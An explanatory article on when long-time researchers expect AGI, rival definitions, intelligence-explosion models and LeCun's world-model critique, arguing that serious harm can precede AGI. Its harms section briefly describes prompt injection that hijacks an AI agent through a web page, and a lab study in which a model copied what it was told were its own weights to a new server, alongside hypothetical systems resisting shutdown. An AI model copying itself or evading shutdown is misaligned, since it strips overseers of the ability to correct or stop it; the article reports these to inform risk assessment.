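# Long-time AI researchers on when AGI will arrive, and the argument that serious harm can come first

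## What is being forecast, and what counts as harm before AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, at least as well. Researchers have predicted its arrival since the field began in the 1950s. Governments began to consider these predictions after November 2022, when the US company OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. Long-time researchers now disagree about whether AGI is a few years away, several decades away or impossible with present methods. Many in each group still think AI can do serious harm well before AGI exists.

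The forecast of when AGI will arrive and the claim that serious harm can come first are separate, and either can be right without the other. If AGI arrives in 2029 and the safeguards on weaker systems hold until then, a forecast of 2029 will have been right and the harm claim wrong. If AGI never arrives, but in 2035 a criminal group shuts down a country's hospitals for a month using an AI system that is good only at breaking into computers, the harm claim will have been right, whatever anyone had said about dates. A later arrival does leave more years in which weaker systems can do damage, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2060 has, if anything, more reason to worry about those systems than one who expects it in 2028.

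### Rival definitions of AGI

Both claims use the term AGI, which people define differently. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They argue that the term has no precise meaning and that definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. Events in September 2026 gave their argument some support. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The definition also determines what period "harm before AGI" covers. That period is already over if Huang is right, but it may last several more decades under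 a strict definition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that outsiders can check. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test is adapted from those psychologists use on people and gives equal weight to ten cognitive abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision. It deliberately leaves out physical skill. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% but kept no new memories would work like a person with amnesia.

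*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and a similar one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who speaks of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". It argues that human cognition is itself specialized, so a machine that matched it would not be general. This objection is to the word "general", and a forecaster can still put a date on human-level ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical problem, which is that the well-educated-adult definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

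Surveys of researchers set a higher bar. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation on the same terms. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work where being human itself matters, such as sitting on a jury. Although the two targets sound nearly identical, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, notes that an older survey used HLMI for an easier target, machines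 that do most professions as well as a typical person. Superintelligence, which means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, lies further out than AGI.

Surgery, one of the jobs in the survey, shows how much these definitions can differ. A system might read the scans, plan the operation, explain the risks to the patient and learn from every case, but have no hands. If its other mental abilities are as good, it meets the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. It fails HLMI because it cannot remove an appendix. Whether it meets OpenAI's definition depends on how much of the economy's valuable work needs hands. If the system gained a robot arm that operated better than any surgeon but at twice the price, it would still fail HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper too. If the price fell below a surgeon's, surgery would be automatable, even if every hospital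 refused to buy the machine. A version that operated superbly but forgot each patient overnight could take over surgeons' operations and still fail the well-educated-adult test from Hendrycks and colleagues.

Forecasters also need to specify which event they are dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; ordinary products use it; and the economy measurably changes. Factories took two to four decades to turn electric power into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months), so the delays may be shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

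Researchers who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about when it will arrive. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned that dangerous AI may come soon, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large language models, both co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

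### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. In its full form, it is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve never falls, and it need not reach 100%, since the event may never happen. The median forecast is the year when the curve crosses 50%. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, such as the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and fitted a curve to them. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) urges reporting at least two points on the curve, never the median alone.

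Two invented forecasters, Smith and Jones, show why. Each has a median of 2040.

| | AGI by the end of 2030 | AGI in 2031–2040 | AGI later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Jones | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a policymaker is deciding whether to pay for testing laboratories, trained staff and emergency plans that would be ready just before 2030. These preparations cost 10 units, would prevent 100 units of damage if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and are worth nothing otherwise. They are worth paying for if the probability of AGI by then is above 10%, which is the cost divided by the damage prevented. Smith's forecast gives a probability of 5% and an expected saving of 5 units, while Jones's gives 25% and 25 units, so the preparations are worth their cost only on Jones's forecast. A policymaker who heard only "2040" from each forecaster would have made the same decision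 in both cases.

In practice, the drawbacks of acting early are harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favor large firms over small ones and discourage an unknowable amount of research. Such drawbacks raise the probability needed to justify acting, and they favor spending that is useful whenever AGI arrives, such as on government expertise in testing AI systems. But a probability well short of 50% can still be enough. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice nonprofit, compares the situation to an airplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, where disagreement among the experts is no reason to board.

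Smith and Jones would also disagree if 2030 passed without AGI. Smith's chance of AGI by 2040 would then be 45 out of the remaining 95, or about 47%, and Jones's would be 25 out of 75, or about 33%. Jones had sounded more alarmed than Smith but would now be less alarmed about the 2030s, so the policymaker should ask both of them again.

Researchers often give a range instead, such as "5 to 20 years". In January 2026, that means from the start of 2031 to the end of 2045, but if someone repeats the range later without its starting year, it will seem to refer to later dates. If the speaker is 90% sure of the range and splits the remaining probability evenly between earlier and later dates, the chance of AGI before 2031 is 5%, which is Smith's figure. If the speaker is only 50% sure, the same even split gives 25%, which is Jones's figure. Because the range fits both forecasts, the policymaker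 cannot use it to decide whether to prepare. The range also leaves out which definition of AGI the speaker has in mind, whether the date marks a laboratory result or wide use, and what the speaker assumes about the world in the meantime. Grace and colleagues, for example, told their HLMI respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

### Whose forecasts these are

A long-time researcher is someone who has worked on or closely studied AI for about twenty years or more. Most survey respondents do not qualify. Those in the survey by Grace and colleagues had spent a median of five years in their area of AI, so its averages are weak evidence of what long-time researchers think.

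The argument for giving veterans extra weight is that they have seen confident predictions fail. Researchers who were active in the 1980s watched the market for expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, boom and collapse. They then worked through an "AI winter", when money and interest were scarce. They know how a method can impress in demonstrations and stall afterwards. The argument is weaker for someone who joined the field in 2005, because AI has mostly done better than people expected since then.

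Long careers are also a reason to give veterans' forecasts less weight. A scientist who has spent thirty years on one approach has pride and reputation as reasons to think that AGI needs it, or that a rival approach will fail. Forecasting is also a separate skill. 80,000 Hours observes that a researcher can publish for years on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. People with strong forecasting records usually know less about AI, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise matters more. A veteran's reasons therefore deserve close study, but a long career gives the predicted year no special authority.

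### Kinds of harm, and how bad they are

Harm before AGI means serious damage to people or institutions in which an AI system short of AGI plays a substantial part. A fraud does not count if the fraudster would have written the same messages by hand and fooled the same victims, because the AI added nothing. Risk analysts use the term marginal risk for the danger a system adds beyond what existing technology poses.

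Misuse is harm that people deliberately use an AI system to cause, as when a blackmailer makes fake intimate images of a victim. Malfunction is harm from a system that errs or acts against its users' intentions, as when a chatbot makes up a drug dose and a patient takes it. One event can involve both. For example, an attacker may hide instructions in a web page that cause an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to act against its user's intentions when it reads the page. This is misuse by the attacker and also a malfunction from the user's point of view.

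Accumulated harm comes from many smaller effects that interact, rather than from a single decisive event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support fell by about 6% after three months of using it. It is conjecture that a loss this modest in one clinic could lead to deaths across a health service if its AI tools then failed for a week. The experts call the idea that such losses add up to society-wide damage highly speculative.

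Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for example one that copies itself to new computers whenever its operators try to shut it down. In one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with files described as its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces), and the model copied them to a new server. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to actually escape control, and it describes sharp disagreement about whether future systems will. It also distinguishes a passive form, in which society relies so heavily on AI to make decisions that people lose control without any system resisting them.

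Harms of the same kind can differ widely in severity. Misuse, for example, ranges from the theft of one pension to an engineered pandemic. No agreed number of deaths or dollars separates serious harm from catastrophic harm, but a workable test is whether society can absorb the damage and repair it. Serious harm passes that test even though it kills or injures people, ruins livelihoods or disables an institution, as a month without working hospital computers might. Harm is catastrophic when it exceeds what a society can absorb. Examples include the loss of power and water across a continent for half a year and an AI system that nobody can ever switch off again.

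Arguments about AI often confuse serious harm with catastrophe. AI-written scams are well documented, but they don't prove that humanity could die out before AGI arrives. Nor does the absence of an AI catastrophe show that harm before AGI is hype, since people have already been harmed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats evidence and severity as varying from one risk to another. Evidence is strong for harms from AI-generated media and for AI's part in cyberattacks, but for the gravest outcomes it consists mainly of laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

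Catastrophe could come before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define a "Pandemic AI", able to engineer and produce a pathogen that could start a pandemic, and a "Cyberwarfare AI", able to run complex attacks on power grids or banks. They hold that either could arrive before or after AGI. The claim that such systems could lead to catastrophe needs separate evidence for each step. For a pandemic, an AI system would have to give someone knowledge they could not otherwise get, and that person would have to obtain the materials, make the pathogen work and release it. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices gain this knowledge. It remains hard to assess how far the material obstacles would still stop such a person.

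## The case that AGI is years away

Geoffrey Hinton has worked on neural networks since the 1970s and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. In 2023 he cut his estimate of how long machines would take to overtake people from several decades to 20 years or less. Yoshua Bengio also shortened his estimate that year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and two co-founders of DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, settled on dates around 2030 long ago and have changed them little since. These forecasts are for different events, from AI that matches a typical person to AI that surpasses everyone.

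### How Hinton's estimate changed

Hinton described the first change in a CBS interview in March 2023, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. He said that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. When asked about five years, he would not completely rule it out. In May, after leaving Google, he described his old view slightly differently, telling the New York Times he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. That same week he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years on Twitter and said he had little confidence in it.

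Hinton spoke to CBS again in April 2025. Fortune reported him as saying that AGI could arrive in ten years or less. PPC Land, a marketing news site, interpreted the same interview as a forecast of superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of ten years or less. In January 2026 he told the BBC programme Newsnight that superintelligence was roughly ten years away, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of the interview.

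| When he spoke | Event | Estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | General purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | 2028–2043 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence (AGI in one report) | 4 to 19 years, good chance of 10 or less | 2029–2044, good chance by 2035 |
| January 2026 | Superintelligence | About 10 years | About 2036 |
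| September 2026 | AI catastrophe | Maybe 10 years, or less | By 2036 |

Most of the change in Hinton's forecast came in 2023. Both ends of his 2025 range are a year later, in calendar years, than in May 2023, although PPC Land called the 2025 range a significant acceleration. The new part was that he now thought the first half of the range quite likely.

Hinton's "ten years or less" in the last row is not a median forecast for AGI, although his estimate for superintelligence in January was about the same. On Newsnight on 9 September 2026, he said that he used to think 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now maybe ten or even less. 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's report on the interview, ties those numbers to when AI could cause a catastrophe. The presenter had asked about a warning that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within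 a decade. Hinton replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). The routes to disaster he mentioned included cyberattacks and engineered viruses, and people might be able to use AI well short of AGI for either.

Hinton also said in January that ten years earlier, people would have laughed at the idea of an AI that could answer any question at the level of "a not very good expert". He argued that if the next decade brings only as much progress as the last, the result will still seem crazy by today's standards. This is a reason to expect surprising machines by 2036, but it does not show that they will have every ability people have. Hinton's forecasting record can also be questioned. He admits that his 2016 forecast about AI reading medical scans was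 off by a factor of two or three. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has criticized his predictions, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply in October 2026.

### Why Hinton thinks digital networks will overtake brains

Hinton gave a technical reason for changing his mind in 2023. He had long assumed that making computers more like brains would make them more intelligent. In his last years at Google, he worked on low-power hardware that would compute somewhat like a brain, and he realized that it would lack some advantages of conventional computers.

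A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. On a digital computer these strengths are numbers, called weights, that work on any suitable machine. A developer can therefore run 10,000 identical copies and give each one different text. Each copy works out how its weights should change to predict its own text better. After each round, the developer averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. The copies stay identical, and each benefits from what all of them read.

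Brains cannot copy knowledge directly to one another because no two have the same wiring. Even if a surgeon could copy one brain's connection strengths, they would be useless in another. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech, writing and demonstration, and each learner has to rebuild it. Much of what an expert knows dies with the expert, whereas a developer can save a network's weights and load them into new hardware decades later.

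Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries about 100 bits of information. When copies of a network with a trillion connections share all their weights, at 16 bits per weight, they exchange 16 trillion bits, as much as 160 billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to say that many. These figures compare capacity and overstate the gap in knowledge, since most of the bits carry little that is new to the other copies. But even if only one bit in a million did, a single exchange would share what takes a person more than a week of non-stop talking.

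In a television interview reported by Hogg (2023) for Fortune, Hinton also compared the roughly one trillion connections in the largest chatbots with the 100 trillion in a human brain. The chatbots nevertheless hold far more general knowledge than any person. Hinton infers that backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each connection contributed to an error, may be a better way to store knowledge in connections than whatever method the brain uses.

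The argument gives a good reason to think that machines can surpass people, since nothing obvious would stop a group that pools all its experience at the level of one member, but it doesn't show when they will. It also applies mainly to training. After release, most chatbots keep the same weights whatever their users tell them. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which reflects this limitation. Each copy also needs far more text to learn a language than a child hears. Hinton would reply that slow learners can still overtake people if there are enough of them and they share everything, which is true wherever the data exist.

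### Bengio's shorter and more uncertain range

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that researchers had once placed human-level AI decades or even centuries away, but that he now believed it could come within a few years or a few decades. He said the short end worried him most, about five years from then, or 2028. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical areas within that decade or the next, meaning by 2040. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, writes that both men expect superintelligence "in as little as five years". That phrase gives the early end of a range, not either man's median estimate.

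Bengio can no longer rule out the early dates, partly because AI has made progress in reasoning. In a 2019 lecture he argued that neural networks had mastered fast, intuitive judgement but still lacked the slow, deliberate thought a person uses to plan a journey or check a proof. Large language models have since become much better at this kind of thought, which had seemed likely to take decades. He does not claim to know that nothing else is missing, so his range is wide. His case for preparing depends more on the early dates being possible than on their being likely.

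### The forecasts based on growing computing power

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and assumed that each connection makes 200 calculations a second, for a total of 20 million billion calculations a second. He then extended the historical growth in how much computing a dollar buys, and concluded that a $1,000 machine would match one brain by about 2019 and a thousand brains by 2029. The extra decade left time to develop the software, which he thought would come largely from studying how the brain works. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still predicted human-level AI by 2029.

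The forecast uses a rough count of the brain's calculations, but even a large error in that count changes the date fairly little if computing per dollar keeps doubling at a steady rate. If computing per dollar doubles every year, an estimate that is 1,000 times too low delays the result by only ten doublings, or ten years. If each doubling takes two years, the delay is twenty years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast computing per dollar grows and how long that growth continues.

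The weaker step in Kurzweil's argument is the one from hardware to intelligence. A computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program to be intelligent. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's methods, but they mostly trained large networks on enormous amounts of text instead. He was largely wrong about the method but right about the main driver of progress, because the growth in computing he relied on made this training possible.

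Shane Legg read Kurzweil's book around 2001 and drew a conclusion closer to what happened. He reasoned that if computing power and the world's supply of data both grew exponentially for decades, algorithms that improved with more of each would become very valuable. Companies would invest in these algorithms, which would eventually learn from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. At the end of 2011, a year after he helped found DeepMind, Legg wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving his forecast of human-level AGI unchanged. His probability curve peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war. In 2023 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He repeated the figure in December 2025 for what he calls minimal AGI, a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. He expects systems that match the most exceptional human thinkers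 to come later. Minimal AGI is a much lower bar than the surveys' HLMI.

Hassabis defines AGI more strictly than Legg does, as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, and his dates are a little later. When he and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010, they expected AGI to take roughly twenty years. Hassabis told CBS in April 2025 that it would take another five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he kept to an earlier estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He cautioned that AI improves fastest in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers quickly, while testing a prediction in the natural sciences may require a laboratory experiment. He also thought AI still could not come up with a good question or theory.

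Kurzweil and Legg have kept their dates for many years while other people's forecasts moved closer to theirs, and this counts in their favor. But the two dates are not independent evidence, since Legg took much of the argent from Kurzweil. Keeping the same date can also mean that a forecaster pays little attention to news. Legg's forecast leaves half of the probability for years after 2028, so if that year ends without minimal AGI, that alone will not show his forecast to have been wrong, though he will have to give a new median.

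### How AI research could speed itself up

None of these dates requires AI to take over the work of improving AI. If AI did take over that work, progress could become much faster than past trends suggest. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term more broadly, to include cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who disagreed about whether such an explosion could happen, and when.

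In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and 20 others argued that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion, which they define as a dramatic acceleration in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their co-authors on *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The paper came from a University of Cambridge programme on AI policy, and its authors wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

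They concentrate on software: better algorithms, better training data and more efficient use of existing chips. A chip factory takes years to build, but a developer can put an improved AI system to work on the next one almost immediately. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which then produces AI systems that are better or cheaper to run, and these enlarge the workforce again.

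The first round alone could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI system needs about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the few thousand people the leading companies employ today. Allowing for error, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. It assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, and that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models goes to research, leaving none for customers.

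#### The company data and the date of mid-2028

The paper cites figures from Anthropic as evidence that the first part of the loop has begun. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure matters more, because writing code is only one part of research. According to 虎嗅网's account of an October 2026 interview, *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton discussed with GPT an algorithm he had thought of 30 years earlier, and in minutes GPT designed, coded and ran an experiment that would have taken him about a week. He still had to choose the problem and decide what the result meant.

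A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but it may have made research only modestly faster. If the 26% once took 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, research would go about 35% faster, because the remaining 74% would still take as long as before. At 90% the speed-up would be tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. In this simple model, most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which may also be the hardest. Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

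Chan and colleagues base their date on a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the testing organization METR, the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, Chan and colleagues write, then by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to do research projects that take people several months.

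The result depends heavily on which trend holds. There are about 21 months between the paper's publication and mid-2028. If the time horizon started at, say, two working days, seven doublings of three months each would multiply it by 128, to about a working year. The older rate would allow only three doublings, to 16 working days. Even on the faster trend, a system that succeeds half the time needs someone to notice when it has failed. Chan and colleagues call the extrapolation tentative and do not present it as a date for AGI, but they say people should take seriously the possibility of full automation of AI research within the next few years.

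#### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on which effect wins, and economists have a standard equation for this. Let A be the quality of the software and E the amount of research labor. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is how fast the software improves, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more researchers, so E rises in step with A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If it is smaller, progress slows down. The paper expresses this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and an explosion requires r to be above 1.

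In an earlier study, Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI to estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

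The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research. If that happened in mid-2028, which is earlier than the paper's extrapolation implies, the tenfold speed-up would come around the end of 2029. The value of r is also very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals extend below 1, where the loop fades. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates come from a period when companies were also adding computing power very quickly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. That would make the true r lower, though other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's main training, would make it higher. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds at ten or a hundred times that rate.

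### Whether computing power, time or data would slow the loop

Twenty million AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same computers. Many AI ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers may need to run larger experiments as the largest models grow. If so, Whitfill and Wu's 2025 analysis of limited data suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

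Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who are also among the 22 authors, had offered a reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. But this does not fully answer Whitfill and Wu. Suppose that a useful experiment always needs 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, the company can train a model that would previously have needed ten times the chips, but the useful experiment also grows tenfold, so the company can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues accept this point in a note. They reply instead that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI researchers might find better ways to do so. They describe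 the evidence as mixed and say that only more data will settle the question. On present evidence, this limit on experiments is the most serious obstacle to the loop.

Training time is a separate constraint, because the largest runs can take three months or more, however many researchers are available. Chan and colleagues reply that companies can keep improving a model after its main training, and that more efficient training would reach a given level of ability sooner. Ord shows mathematically that if the time between AI generations stays fixed, progress cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large each improvement is. The time between generations would have to shrink towards zero for that to happen. Progress could still be very rapid with a fixed time between generations, so this objection limits only the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, and years of progress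 could still be compressed into months.

Some research tasks may also resist automation. On this point, Chan and colleagues rely on a model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks. But in that model AI can improve hardware as well as software, which makes an intelligence explosion easier, and Chan and colleagues admit that they have no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

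Data could also run short, because at current rates the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support today's pace of progress beyond 2028. Companies have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and coding by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this method, since an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure whether the result improved. Biology suits it less, because cells take time to grow and experiments give noisy results. This method could therefore produce systems that are far better than people at mathematics, coding and AI research but weaker in other fields. Chan and colleagues allow that AI may become superhuman in a few such fields long before it becomes superhuman in general. In that case, an intelligence explosion could begin well before any system met the definition of AGI.

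## The case that AGI still needs major discoveries

Some researchers with careers nearly as long as Hinton's think that today's methods will never produce AGI, however many chips companies buy. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Most of these critics expect machines to match people one day. They disagree with the near-term forecasters about how much science remains to be done, and with one another about which ability today's systems lack.

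Demis Hassabis partly agrees, although he predicts that AGI will arrive early. He said in January 2026 that AGI may need "one or two more breakthroughs", as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). His list of gaps included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

### Predicting what actions will do

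Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to large language models. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that these models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

LeCun argues that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI. One of his arguments, which he went through with Gamble in *AI for the Real World* in spring 2026, compares a chatbot's training text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibers. At one byte per fiber per second, this comes to about 10^14 bytes. A large language model's training text is roughly the same size, and a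 person would need 400,000 years to read it.

The calculation shows that children have a rich source of information besides language, but not that they need it. People blind from birth learn to reason as well as anyone. Most of the visual data is also repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. LeCun answered in 2024 that repetition helps, since a learner can only find patterns in data that has them. His argument about planning is stronger than this one.

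A world model is an internal model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. People do something similar when they work out how to get a sofa through a doorway before lifting it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that a pure language model does no such search, because it only produces one token after another. Newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, which he considers a primitive kind of search. He thinks systems should search among imagined situations instead of words.

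In 2023 LeCun also made a mathematical argument against producing answers one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer off course, and the error is never corrected, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1% and 500 tokens, the probability is 0.7%. But the formula assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes, and current models often do. They can also submit a proof to a checking program and try again if it fails. Physical tasks are a better test of his view because some physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

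#### How JEPA works

Learning a world model from video is hard because much of what a video shows is unpredictable. LeCun says he spent ten years trying to predict video pixel by pixel and essentially failed. He gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in exactly which direction. A network penalized for every wrong pixel minimizes its error by predicting an average of all the directions, a blur that matches no real outcome. Language is easier because the vocabulary is finite, so a model with 100,000 tokens can give each one a probability. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible versions, too many for a model to give each one a probability.

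LeCun's proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the present image x into a list of numbers called a representation. It does the same for a later image y. A second network, the predictor, takes the first representation and an action a, and estimates the second representation. Training reduces the error

‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

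where Enc is the encoder and Pred the predictor. The system never has to draw the later image. For the pen, its representation could record that the pen has fallen and leave out the direction, since including the direction would only add errors.

Minimizing the prediction error is not enough, because an encoder can reduce it to zero without learning anything by giving the same output for every image. Designers therefore also require the representation to keep as much information about the image as possible. Ideally, the representation then keeps only what is both informative and predictable. LeCun compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts a gas's pressure without tracking its molecules. For longer plans, he wants a hierarchy of models in which the higher levels drop more detail and predict further ahead. Similarly, a traveller to Paris decides to fly before working out how to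 reach the airport.

Some evidence suggests that the design works. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* gives its 2025 version, V-JEPA 2, as a technical example. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of its data. In October 2026, Quentin Garrido of AMI Labs proposed combining world models with systems that choose movements quickly. He cited a study with a 70% success rate on robot tasks (김, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, 2026), which is still far too low for a robot to be useful in most homes.

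LeCun could be right that AGI needs a world model but wrong that the model must predict abstract representations. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 instead generates an interactive world frame by frame. If robots learned to plan well with a system like that, it would weaken the case for JEPA but not for world models in general. Language models trained on enough video and robot data might also develop a usable world model, which would count against LeCun's broader claim that the field needs a new approach.

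#### The exception for mathematics, and LeCun's dates

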